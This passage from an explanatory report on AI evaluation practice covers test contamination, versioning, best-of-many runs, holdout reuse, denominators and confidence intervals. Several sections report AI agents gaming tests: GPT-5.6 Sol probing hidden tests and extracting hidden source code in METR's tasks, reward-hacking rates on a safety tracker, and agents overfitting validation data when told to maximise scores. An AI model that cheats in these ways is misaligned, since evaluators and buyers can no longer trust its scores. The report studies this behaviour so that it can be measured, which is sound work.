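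The check can also raise a false alarm. Opoku and Banahene cite earlier work in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions from one benchmark because the rewording made them harder. For evidence that a model did train on a benchmark, they recommend testing whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders often lack. Another option is to write new questions of the same type. When researchers did this for a school mathematics benchmark, scores fell by up to 8% for some model families and hardly at all for others.

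An evaluator with both public and private items can check for contamination by comparing a model's results on the two. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out usually makes little difference to a model's time horizon. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40% without them, mainly because of its high scores on one set of research-engineering tasks. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could unusual skill at such tasks. A report that mentions a contamination check should therefore name the method and the largest effect it could have missed.

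### When to break a freeze

Freezing a test also preserves its mistakes. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Even a perfect mathematician might therefore have scored only about 67%. Keeping the test unchanged would have kept scores comparable, but right answers would still have been marked wrong.

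Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June, after a human review. It lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* gives as 42% of the total. Scores went up, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Epoch handled this well by announcing the fault a month before it published corrected scores, keeping the first version available and retesting a selection of earlier models. It was less careful in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which said that version 2 "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Readers could take this to mean that the models had improved, when corrections to the test had raised the scores of models that hadn't changed.

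METR faced a similar problem when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) plots the old and new estimates together in different colours. METR hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it carried over their old estimates and called the resulting trend a hybrid. Over the whole period, the old and hybrid trends both show time horizons doubling every 196 days. Readers still saw recent progress differently after the change. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, put current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both versions and publishes the raw data, so readers can compare models that have two estimates and see how much of the difference comes from the new tasks.

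A fix in March 2026 then lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The label remained 1.1, so anyone quoting one of these estimates should also give its date. METR also found that other reasonable ways of fitting its curve would lower recent models' time horizons at 50% reliability by up to 35%, and raise those at 80% reliability by up to 100%. Evaluators who use a statistical model to produce their headline figure therefore need to freeze that model too.

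These cases suggest a rule for breaking a freeze. The evaluator should provide:

- A new version number, so that nobody compares scores from two different tests by accident.
- A stated reason, including who found the fault and whether they looked for errors in the model's successes as well as its failures.
- Old and new scores side by side for the same checkpoint, which show how much of the change comes from the test.
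- New scores for earlier models, because a correction may help one model more than another. If an earlier model is no longer available, the evaluator can label its old score, as METR did.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering versions as software developers do, changing the first digit for a major redesign and the last for a bug fix. It also tells evaluators who revise a test repeatedly to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The effect on results is the most useful of these to readers, because even small corrections can change a score substantially, as they did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

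This rule also limits abuse. A developer that repeatedly issued "corrections" in its own favour would have to publish the old score each time, and readers would see the pattern.

### The dates in the invented example

The hypothetical developer's dates are in the wrong order twice. It finished its scenarios on 10 March, ten days before it froze the final checkpoint, and the staff who trained the assistant could read the scenarios. The developer can fix this for the current model only by testing it on scenarios those staff haven't seen.

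The developer can more easily repair its late change to the grading prompt, by applying the old prompt to the saved records of the same run. If the old prompt gives 91%, the developer should publish 91% for version 1.0 and 94% for version 1.1, with the reason for the change. It should also regrade the other 11 checkpoints, since the new prompt may have changed which one scored best.

The outside group finished its scenarios on 1 March, and the developer froze the checkpoint on 20 March. Readers have to trust that the group kept the scenarios secret for those 19 days. If the group had written them after the freeze, the developer couldn't have trained this checkpoint on them.

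Neither party says when it froze its harness, exclusion rule or pass threshold. The date of the developer's exclusion rule matters most. If the developer decided to leave out crashed scenarios after the run, it already knew how excluding those 20 would affect the score, whereas before the run it would not have known which scenarios would crash.

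## How often has the test been run?

A developer can run a frozen test many times, and a score means less when it is the best of many. A report should therefore state how many trials each item had, how many times the whole test was run, and how many times its results were used. These counts are easy to confuse. For example, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends several "runs per task", which this report calls trials.

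### Trials: how many attempts at each item?

Suppose that a model attempts each of 200 items ten times and has a 50% chance of success every time. From the same 2,000 attempts, an evaluator could report any of these figures:

| Figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | Successful trials as a share of all trials | 50% |
| pass@10 | Items on which at least one of ten trials succeeds | 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9% |
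| Success in all ten trials | Items on which every trial succeeds | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1% |
| Best of ten runs | The highest total, if each round of 200 attempts counts as a separate run | About 55% |

If a model succeeds on an item with probability p and the trials are independent, its pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k trials) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding in all k trials is pᵏ.

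The right figure depends on how people will use the model. If a programmer can test ten attempts and keep one that works, pass@10 is reasonable. It also suits a test of whether an attacker can get past a safeguard, since the attacker needs only one success. It is a poor measure of whether an assistant stays within its authorised scope, because nine violations and one well-behaved attempt would count as a success. An assistant with a 94% chance of staying within scope on each task would get through ten such tasks without a violation only about 54% of the time.

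An average can also hide which items a model fails. A model that always solves half the items and never solves the other half has a mean success rate of 50%, a pass@10 of 50% and a 50% rate of success in all ten trials. Researchers at Princeton University point out that a developer can work on a fixed set of failures, whereas a system whose failures change from one attempt to the next is hard to rely on at all. In a study of 14 models with five trials per task, they found that consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

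The number of trials needed depends on how much a model's results vary when the same item is repeated. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe a way to choose the number. They run ten trials on each of 100 random items, then measure the variance between trials of the same item and the variance between the items' average results. There are enough trials when the variance within items, divided by the number of trials, is much smaller than the variance between items. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of half the items and a 10% chance of passing each of the rest. The variance within an item is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance between items is 0.16. With one trial per item, the noise is 0.09, more than half the variance between items. Five trials reduce it to 0.018, and further trials would add little.

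Extra trials reduce only the noise from the model's randomness. Ten trials on each of 200 scenarios still cover only 200 scenarios, and if those happen to be easy, the score will be too high however often the model attempts them.

### Runs: how lucky is the best one?

In the invented example, the developer ran its suite on 12 checkpoints and reported the best score, 94%. Suppose all 12 actually stay within scope 90% of the time. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate due to chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 12 will on average be about 1.63 standard errors above the true rate, or about 93.5%. That is close to the reported 94%, even though no checkpoint is better than any other.

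In this case, a single run would reach 94% about 3% of the time, but at least one of 12 runs would do so about a third of the time. The expected best score would be 91.2% with two runs, 92.5% with five and 94.8% with 50. Smaller tests inflate the best score more. With 60 scenarios instead of 200, the best of 12 runs would average about 96%.

The checkpoints in a real project are usually related, however, and tend to pass and fail the same scenarios. If the suite happens to be easy for one, it is probably easy for all, and choosing the highest score gains nothing from luck that every checkpoint shares. If the correlation between scores is ρ, the expected gain from choosing the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example, the gain of 3.5 points falls to about 2.4 points with a correlation of 0.5, and to about 1.1 with a correlation of 0.9. The shared luck still affects the best score as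 much as it affects the average of the 12.

The checkpoint with the highest score may also really be better. If the checkpoints' true rates varied about as much as chance makes their scores vary, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average would be real. The developer can check whether the lead is real by testing the winner once on fresh scenarios. Rerunning it on the old ones would show whether the model's randomness had raised its score, but not whether those scenarios happened to suit it.

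Publishing all 12 scores would help readers too. If most are around 90% and one is 94%, luck is a good explanation for the highest score. A steady climb from 84% to 94% looks more like the result of training, although the scores wouldn't show whether the assistant had improved in general or only on this suite.

### Private tests on LMArena

Developers have made the same kind of selection on a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of two million comparisons from LMArena, the voting site where Meta had entered its customised Llama 4 Maverick. They found that some companies had tested several versions of a model under anonymous names before publishing a score for one of them. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta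 had 16 more on a separate ranking for images, making 43 in total. They found none from academic labs.

Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

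Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on LMArena, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than rival models. They disclose this stake in the dispute.

The site, now called Arena, replied that the selection effect is small and temporary. Arena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which then fades towards zero because users keep voting on the released model. It says any company may test privately, it had published its policy in March 2024, and the two scores for the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also objects to a simulation in the paper, arguing that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this simulation, with about 100 points from ten versions in a summary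 and about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

Arena is probably right that the simulated gains are too large. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about plus or minus 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical versions would score a little over 20 points too high through luck, and this excess would shrink as votes accumulated. But 17 points were enough to move a model past four competitors, so even a modest gain can change a model's rank when scores are close.

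Fresh votes remove only the part of a score that came from luck. If a company tries 27 versions and keeps the one whose style LMArena's voters like most, new votes from the same kind of people will still favor it. Willison objected that the site's first replies did not address the unpublished scores, which would have shown how well the companies were doing at building models. Arena has since said that it will mark a model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel. Its April 2026 policy also requires a company to confirm in writing that the version it tested is the one it will release.

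A developer's own suite lacks even this protection, because nobody adds new scenarios to it after the launch. If a model scores well by luck on the 200 fixed scenarios, there are no new results to correct the score.

### Uses: how a held-out test becomes part of development

Choosing among finished checkpoints is a mild form of test reuse. More often, developers look at a result, change the model and test again, so each version depends on the previous one's results. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis. The usual margins of error don't apply to it, because they assume the model was chosen without using the test items.

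This can happen to people who follow what looks like careful practice. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created 20,000 data points with random attributes and labelled each one at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the data for training and held out the other half to check the results. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training half, kept only those that the holdout half confirmed, and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both halves but did no better than chance on fresh data.

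An attacker can do this deliberately using only total scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a competition that scores lists of yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. Each kept list is right slightly more often than wrong on the scored questions, so the combined list does much better on those questions but no better on any others. The false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. If competitors had fixed all their answers in advance, the largest error would grow only with √(log k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the false gain by ten, but would multiply the largest error for fixed answers by only about 1.4.

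### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to answer many questions about a holdout set while revealing very little of it. Their algorithm, called Thresholdout, needs a training set, a holdout set, a tolerance (such as four percentage points) and a budget B. It works as follows:

1. The analyst asks for a measurement, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set and compares the two.
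3. If the difference is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
4. If the difference is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the tolerance so that an analyst can't work out the holdout result by probing for the exact cut-off. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from fitting the holdout set and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

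The guarantee covers m questions, with an error of at most τ on every answer and a probability of failure of at most β. It holds until the budget runs out, provided that the number of holdout items is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The first factor is roughly the number of items the analyst would need if all the questions had been fixed in advance. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so asking more of them requires few extra items. But each finding that a model has overfitted uses up part of the budget, B, and a larger B requires more items.

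The constants make this guarantee useless for most AI evaluations. With 12 questions, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the full theorem requires more than four million items. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment. An evaluator with 200 scenarios can still apply the principle by giving the developer half of them, keeping the other half secret, and revealing only whether the two scores roughly agree.

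### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs to show only the best result so far, and Blum and Hardt use this to get a simpler method. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and then handles each submission like this:

1. Score the submission on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the previous best by more than the step, publish its score, rounded to the nearest step, as the new best.
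3. If it doesn't, show the previous best again.

An entrant who makes a tiny change therefore can't tell whether it helped or hurt slightly. If the published score moves in steps of one point, it can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are, so entrants can't learn much about the hidden items.

After k submissions scored on n items, the Ladder's error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log k/n)^(1/2), so the Ladder isn't far from the best possible. A variant sets the step automatically by requiring each new submission to beat the old best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. When Blum and Hardt applied this variant to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed, so the protection would have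 done very little harm to honest competitors.

The Ladder assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. The same would apply to a developer whose teams each get their own feedback and then share it.

### Does reuse do as much damage as theory allows?

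For years, the evidence was more reassuring than the theory. In 2019, Recht and colleagues reported how models performed on new test sets built for long-used image-recognition benchmarks. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), accuracy differed between the new and old items, but progress on the old tests mostly carried over. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of severe overfitting.

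Blum and Hardt had already suggested that a researcher who pays attention only to clear improvements over the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, which would be one reason. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) discusses another reason, that researchers try fewer truly different ideas than they run experiments.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related explanation with research agents built on Claude. The agents developed models for eight datasets, including some for language. Some agents saw full scores on a validation set, while others learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, and did just as well. In another test, a fresh agent could largely reproduce the winning method's performance from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for the quirks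 of particular test items.

The result changed when agents could see the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents hadn't seen. These false gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce the method from a short description. So with the same agents, reusing a test could be harmless or make its results unreliable, depending on what the agents could see and were told to do.

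Allouah and Duchi give another reason not to rely on the older evidence. The Ladder argument works when there is one measure of "best", but AI benchmarks often report many scores, and a model can set a record on one after another. They prove that once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the number of items needed can grow with √k again. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. Each submission was a random rule for sending each question to one of two existing models. They looked for false winners, entries that came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. When the feedback revealed only new records in the overall score, the attack produced a false winner 49% of the time on average. When it also revealed any set of task scores that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%.

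No ordinary developer makes 32,768 random submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work causes such damage. But a developer can read the failures, which their attacker couldn't do. The reassuring studies also mostly support rankings, not exact scores. A buyer who wants to know whether an assistant stays within scope 94% of the time needs the score itself to be right, and the scores shifted in the image-recognition tests.

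The number of test items also matters. For 50 attempts on 5,000 validation items with one-bit feedback, Bertran and colleagues calculate guaranteed margins of 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 after the seventh improvement. With the 200 scenarios of the invented example, the same formula gives margins of about 12 and 23.5 points. These are worst-case figures, and the real error is probably much smaller, but the developer can't use the formula to prove that using the test 12 times did no harm.

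### What to log

A developer can keep the necessary record automatically, since software starts most test runs anyway. For each run, the log should contain:

- the date, the checkpoint and the version of the test
- the number of trials per item, and how the evaluator combined them
- whether the run finished, because stopping a run that is going badly is another way of choosing the best
- who saw the results, and whether they saw a total, a score for each requirement, or the failed items themselves
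- what they changed afterwards

The public report can be shorter, but it needs the totals, the scores from the other runs and a sentence on how the developer used them. Abbas and colleagues go further and propose a shared database of trusted evaluation results with their provenance, mainly so that organisations don't waste money repeating each other's work. The database would also make it harder to forget an unreported run.

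For the invented example, the summary might look like this:

| Invented example | Developer's suite | Outside group's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per scenario | 1 | 1 |
| Runs | 12, all finished | 1, finished |
| Uses | 12: training staff saw every score and read the failed scenarios | 1: the developer read the report after fixing the final checkpoint |
| Figure reported | Best of 12 | Only result |

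The important entry is that the training staff read the failed scenarios. They would learn much less from seeing a total score twelve times than from reading 20 failures carefully once. If a report gives the number of uses but not the level of detail the staff saw, readers could overestimate or underestimate how much the staff learned.

### When does an outside test stop being held out?

An outside test stops being held out once its findings guide a change to the model. Suppose the developer learns that its assistant failed 12 of the outside group's 60 scenarios, trains it to handle those cases, and asks for a retest. The new version scores 95%. The first score of 80% is still a held-out result for the original checkpoint, but the 95% partly measures how well the developer fixed the failures it knew about.

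How much the retest can show depends on what the developer received:

| What the developer learned | What a retest on the same items can show |
|---|---|
| The overall score only | Probably still a fair estimate, if the developer has had few such scores |
| A score for each requirement | Whether the weak requirements improved, with some risk that the developer worked towards this group's style of scenario |
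| The failed scenarios or transcripts | Whether the developer fixed those failures, but little about similar ones |

The outside group can keep the test fresh by writing more scenarios than it needs and holding some in reserve. Withholding the details would also keep it fresh, but would defeat one of the main purposes of testing, which is to get faults repaired. After a fix, the group can run the old scenarios to check the repair and the reserved ones to check whether it generalises, and report the two scores separately.

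Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer has changed a model in response to an earlier evaluation. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Some companies may have done nothing, and others may have made a fix without announcing it. An unannounced fix is good for users, but the next evaluator to run the same items could mistake fixes to those specific failures for a broader improvement in safety. Developers should therefore tell evaluators which of their earlier findings led to changes before they test the next version.

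## What is each percentage a percentage of?

Evaluators can get several percentages from one set of outputs by dividing by different totals. Suppose that an agent goes through a test of 50 items four times, with one trial per item in each run. The fourth run breaks off after 30 items, so the evaluator has 180 results instead of the 200 it planned. The agent succeeds 106 times in the three full runs and 20 times in the last. The evaluator could report any of these figures:

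| What the evaluator counts | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials, out of those planned | 126 of 200 | 63% |
| Successful trials, out of those finished | 126 of 180 | 70% |
| Items on which the agent succeeded at least once | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Runs that reached a pass mark of 65% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Finished runs that reached the pass mark | 3 of 3 | 100% |

Each figure is correct, but a reader who sees only "70%" or "100%" can't tell what it is a percentage of. The simplest fix is to print the count beside the percentage and say what is being counted, as in "126 of 180 finished trials".

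### Crashes, faulty items and refusals

When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it scored them on 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI (2025) explained in a footnote that the other 23 wouldn't run on its infrastructure. The scores were 69.1% for o3 and 68.1% for o4-mini, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI*.

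Readers can calculate how much such an exclusion could matter. If a model succeeds on k items and the evaluator has left out E of the original N, the score on all N must lie between k/N and (k + E)/N. For o3, the score would be 65.9% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 70.5% if it solved them all.

The real effect was probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the same 500 problems, typically because their tests need network access or they require conflicting software versions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the largest possible effect of these omissions at 3.2 percentage points. But models had already solved 11 of the 16 in other people's tests, and leaving out all 16 would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

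The exclusions matter more when readers compare scores from different sources. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, after fixing the faults. OpenAI's 477 and Epoch's 484 have at least 461 problems in common, but up to 39 could be in only one set. If both parties published the identifiers of the problems they scored, anyone could recalculate both results on the shared ones.

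Exclusions also matter more as scores rise. On 1 September 2026, the best score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking was 97.0%. That would be 15 failures on 500 problems, fewer than the 23 problems OpenAI left out the year before.

Faulty items can also distort a score if they are left in. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model's code has to pass two sets of tests hidden from the model, one to check the repair and another to check that nothing else has broken. If the tests are wrong, they can reject a good repair. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems contain errors, which would be 25 to 50 problems, more than either company excluded for technical reasons.

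There is a good argument for leaving out crashes, because an evaluator who marks an empty response as wrong is partly measuring the hosting service. The Decoder reported that when Epoch ran one open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 hosting services, the model's score on the GPQA science questions ranged from below 40% with the worst to around 80% with the best. The causes included rate limits and empty or truncated responses.

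But an agent can also cause a crash. On SWE-bench, an evaluator can check whether it did, because every problem comes with a human-written fix. If the tests fail to run even with that fix, the agent didn't cause the crash. OpenAI used the same 477 problems for all its runs, so it didn't drop a problem because a particular model had crashed on it.

Refusals need a separate rule because their meaning depends on the claim being tested. If a test asks whether a model knows enough to help make a weapon, a refusal shows that its safeguards worked, but not what it knows. Counting the refusal as a failure would make the model look less capable than it is. In a test of whether an assistant stays within its authorised scope, a useless assistant that refuses every task would score 100%, because it never goes beyond its scope. For both kinds of test, a report should give the number of refusals and say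 how the evaluator counted them.

### Detected cheating

One of METR's results varied by more than a factor of 20 depending on how cheating was counted. METR estimates a model's time horizon from its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so changing what counts as a success affects the estimated number of hours.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

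| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon at 50% reliability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | — |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the first figure is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and that the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

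Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it wasn't a neutral choice. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. With the cheating attempts discarded, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

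Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds honestly in 50, fails in 30 and cheats in 20. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% (50 of 80) if the evaluator discards the attempts where it cheated. The 62.5% is a fair estimate for all 100 attempts only if the agent could have succeeded honestly in 62.5% of the discarded attempts. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 62.5% is too high.

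Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer, who wants the job done as instructed. OpenAI followed the same rule in 2025 when it let o3 and o4-mini browse the web during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A second model read every attempt, and OpenAI marked an attempt as incorrect if o3 or o4-mini had found a page written mainly to answer that exact question.

However, this rule is less cautious when the question is whether a model has become dangerous. A model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the rule underestimates its ability. METR therefore judged the risk using other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities instead of the 11.3 hours, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. METR was right to publish all three estimates, since readers with different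 questions need different ones.

### A count from all items to those scored

CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised clinical trials, requires a flow diagram of what happened to everyone in the study. The diagram starts with the number of people the researchers considered, gives the number who left at each stage and why, and ends with the number in the final analysis.

Patients often leave a clinical trial for reasons connected with the treatment. If those with the worst side effects stop taking a drug, and researchers analyse only the patients who finished, the drug will look safer than it is. Researchers therefore often analyse all patients in their originally assigned groups, including those who stopped. The equivalent for an AI test is to keep crashed items in the denominator, at least in a second version of the score.

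AI evaluators could use the same kind of count. For the invented example, it would look like this:

| Invented example | Developer's suite | Outside group's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in the suite | 220 | 60 |
| Removed as faulty | 0 | 0 |
| Left out because they crashed | 20 | 0 |
| Left out because the assistant cheated | 0 | 0 |
| Scenarios scored | 200 | 60 |
| Stayed within scope | 188 | 48 |
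| Went beyond scope | 12 | 12 |

The developer and the outside group both found 12 violations. Their scores differ only because the developer divided by 200 and the outside group by 60.

Readers can also use the count to recalculate the developer's score under a different rule for crashes. The score would be 85.5% (188 of 220) if all 20 crashes counted as failures, and 94.5% (208 of 220) if the assistant would have stayed within scope in all of them. The developer's 94% is therefore close to the most favourable figure possible. The outside group excluded nothing, so its 80% doesn't depend on how exclusions are treated.

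If a test has several trials per item, the evaluator should report the number of trials as well as the number of items. An item that loses two of its five trials to crashes is still in the test, so the item count alone would not show the loss.

### Is the percentage possible?

Readers can sometimes discover that a denominator is wrong or missing by using simple arithmetic. In 2016 Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) as a way to find errors in psychology articles. It relies on the fact that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. If each of 25 items is either a pass or a failure, for instance, the only possible scores are 0%, 4%, 8% and so on. To apply the test to an evaluation score:

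1. Multiply the percentage by the stated number of items and divide by 100.
2. Take the whole numbers just below and just above the result.
3. Turn each back into a percentage and round it as the report did.

If neither matches the published score, that score isn't a simple share of the stated number of items. Brown and Heathers examined 260 articles and found 71 that gave enough detail for the test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible value.

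The test can rule out a percentage with one decimal place only if there are fewer than 1,000 items, and a whole percentage only if there are fewer than 100. In the invented example, "94%" could be 188 of 200 or 207 of 220, so the test wouldn't reveal the 20 crashes. "94.0%" would rule out 220, because 207 of 220 rounds to 94.1%.

A percentage that no whole number of solved problems could produce often has an innocent explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini's 68.1% matches 325 of 477 problems, but o3's 69.1% falls between 329 of 477 (69.0%) and 330 of 477 (69.2%). No whole number out of 500 gives 69.1% either. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, in which case the denominator is the number of trials rather than problems. For example, 659 successes in two runs of 477 problems would give 69.1%.

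Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of safety results on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task or get a good score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating "in just 0.8% of scenarios". Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives 0.8%, across 25 scenarios. But one scenario out of 25 is 4%, so 0.8% can't be a share of 25 scenarios.

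Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the "Share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios," where a run is one attempt at one scenario. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating for each scenario, then averages the 25 shares. Faisal adds that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in one of five runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios, its score would be 20% divided by 25, or 0.8%.

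The models cannot all have made 125 attempts, five for each scenario, even though 0.8% is one in 125. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported that the tracker also gives 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of these is a possible share of 125. Some scenarios probably have several variants and therefore more attempts than others, so readers would need the number of attempts at each scenario to turn the 0.8% into a count.

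An average of scenario rates can also differ greatly from the share of all attempts in which an agent cheated. Suppose an agent cheats in all five attempts at one scenario and in none of 45 attempts at another. The average of the two scenario rates is 50%, but the agent cheated in only 10% of its attempts. It is sensible to average by scenario so that a scenario with many variants doesn't dominate the result, but the report has to say that the evaluator did so.

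Gray Swan (2026) gave even less detail in its press release, where it said that five named models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates, "all between 0.7% and 9.5%". GPT-6.2 Astra isn't among the five, and 0.7% is lower than the 0.8% that news reports called the lowest. A rerun or a mislabelled model could explain this. Readers wouldn't have to guess if the percentages appeared with counts and exact model versions.

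Another percentage in the tracker has been reported with two different meanings. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 94.3% in a test of hidden malicious instructions. Fakti.bg called this an attack success rate, while UA.News described it as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. If 94.3% is the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks succeeds, and the attacks are independent and equally strong, each attack succeeds only about 17% of the time. That would still be a serious weakness, but a very different one from nearly every attack succeeding.

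### How uncertain is a single score?

Once readers know the count, they can calculate a confidence interval. A common method for a pass rate is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ is no more than z standard errors away, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

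A simpler formula, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works well for large samples and mid-range scores but fails near 0% and 100%. If a model passes all 60 items, for example, the simpler formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, but 60 passes can't prove that the model never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 94.0% to 100%.

For the invented example, the Wilson intervals are:

| Invented example | Score | 95% interval |
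|---|---|---|
| Developer's suite, crashes left out | 188 of 200, or 94% | 89.8% to 96.5% |
| Developer's suite, crashes counted as failures | 188 of 220, or 85.5% | 80.2% to 89.5% |
| Outside group's suite | 48 of 60, or 80% | 68.2% to 88.2% |

The developer's two intervals don't even overlap, although they come from the same outputs. A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for the choice of denominator, so printing "89.8% to 96.5%" beside the 94% could give readers false confidence if the assistant caused the crashes. (Whether the developer's score really differs from the outside group's is a question for an interval on the difference between them, which requires a separate calculation.)

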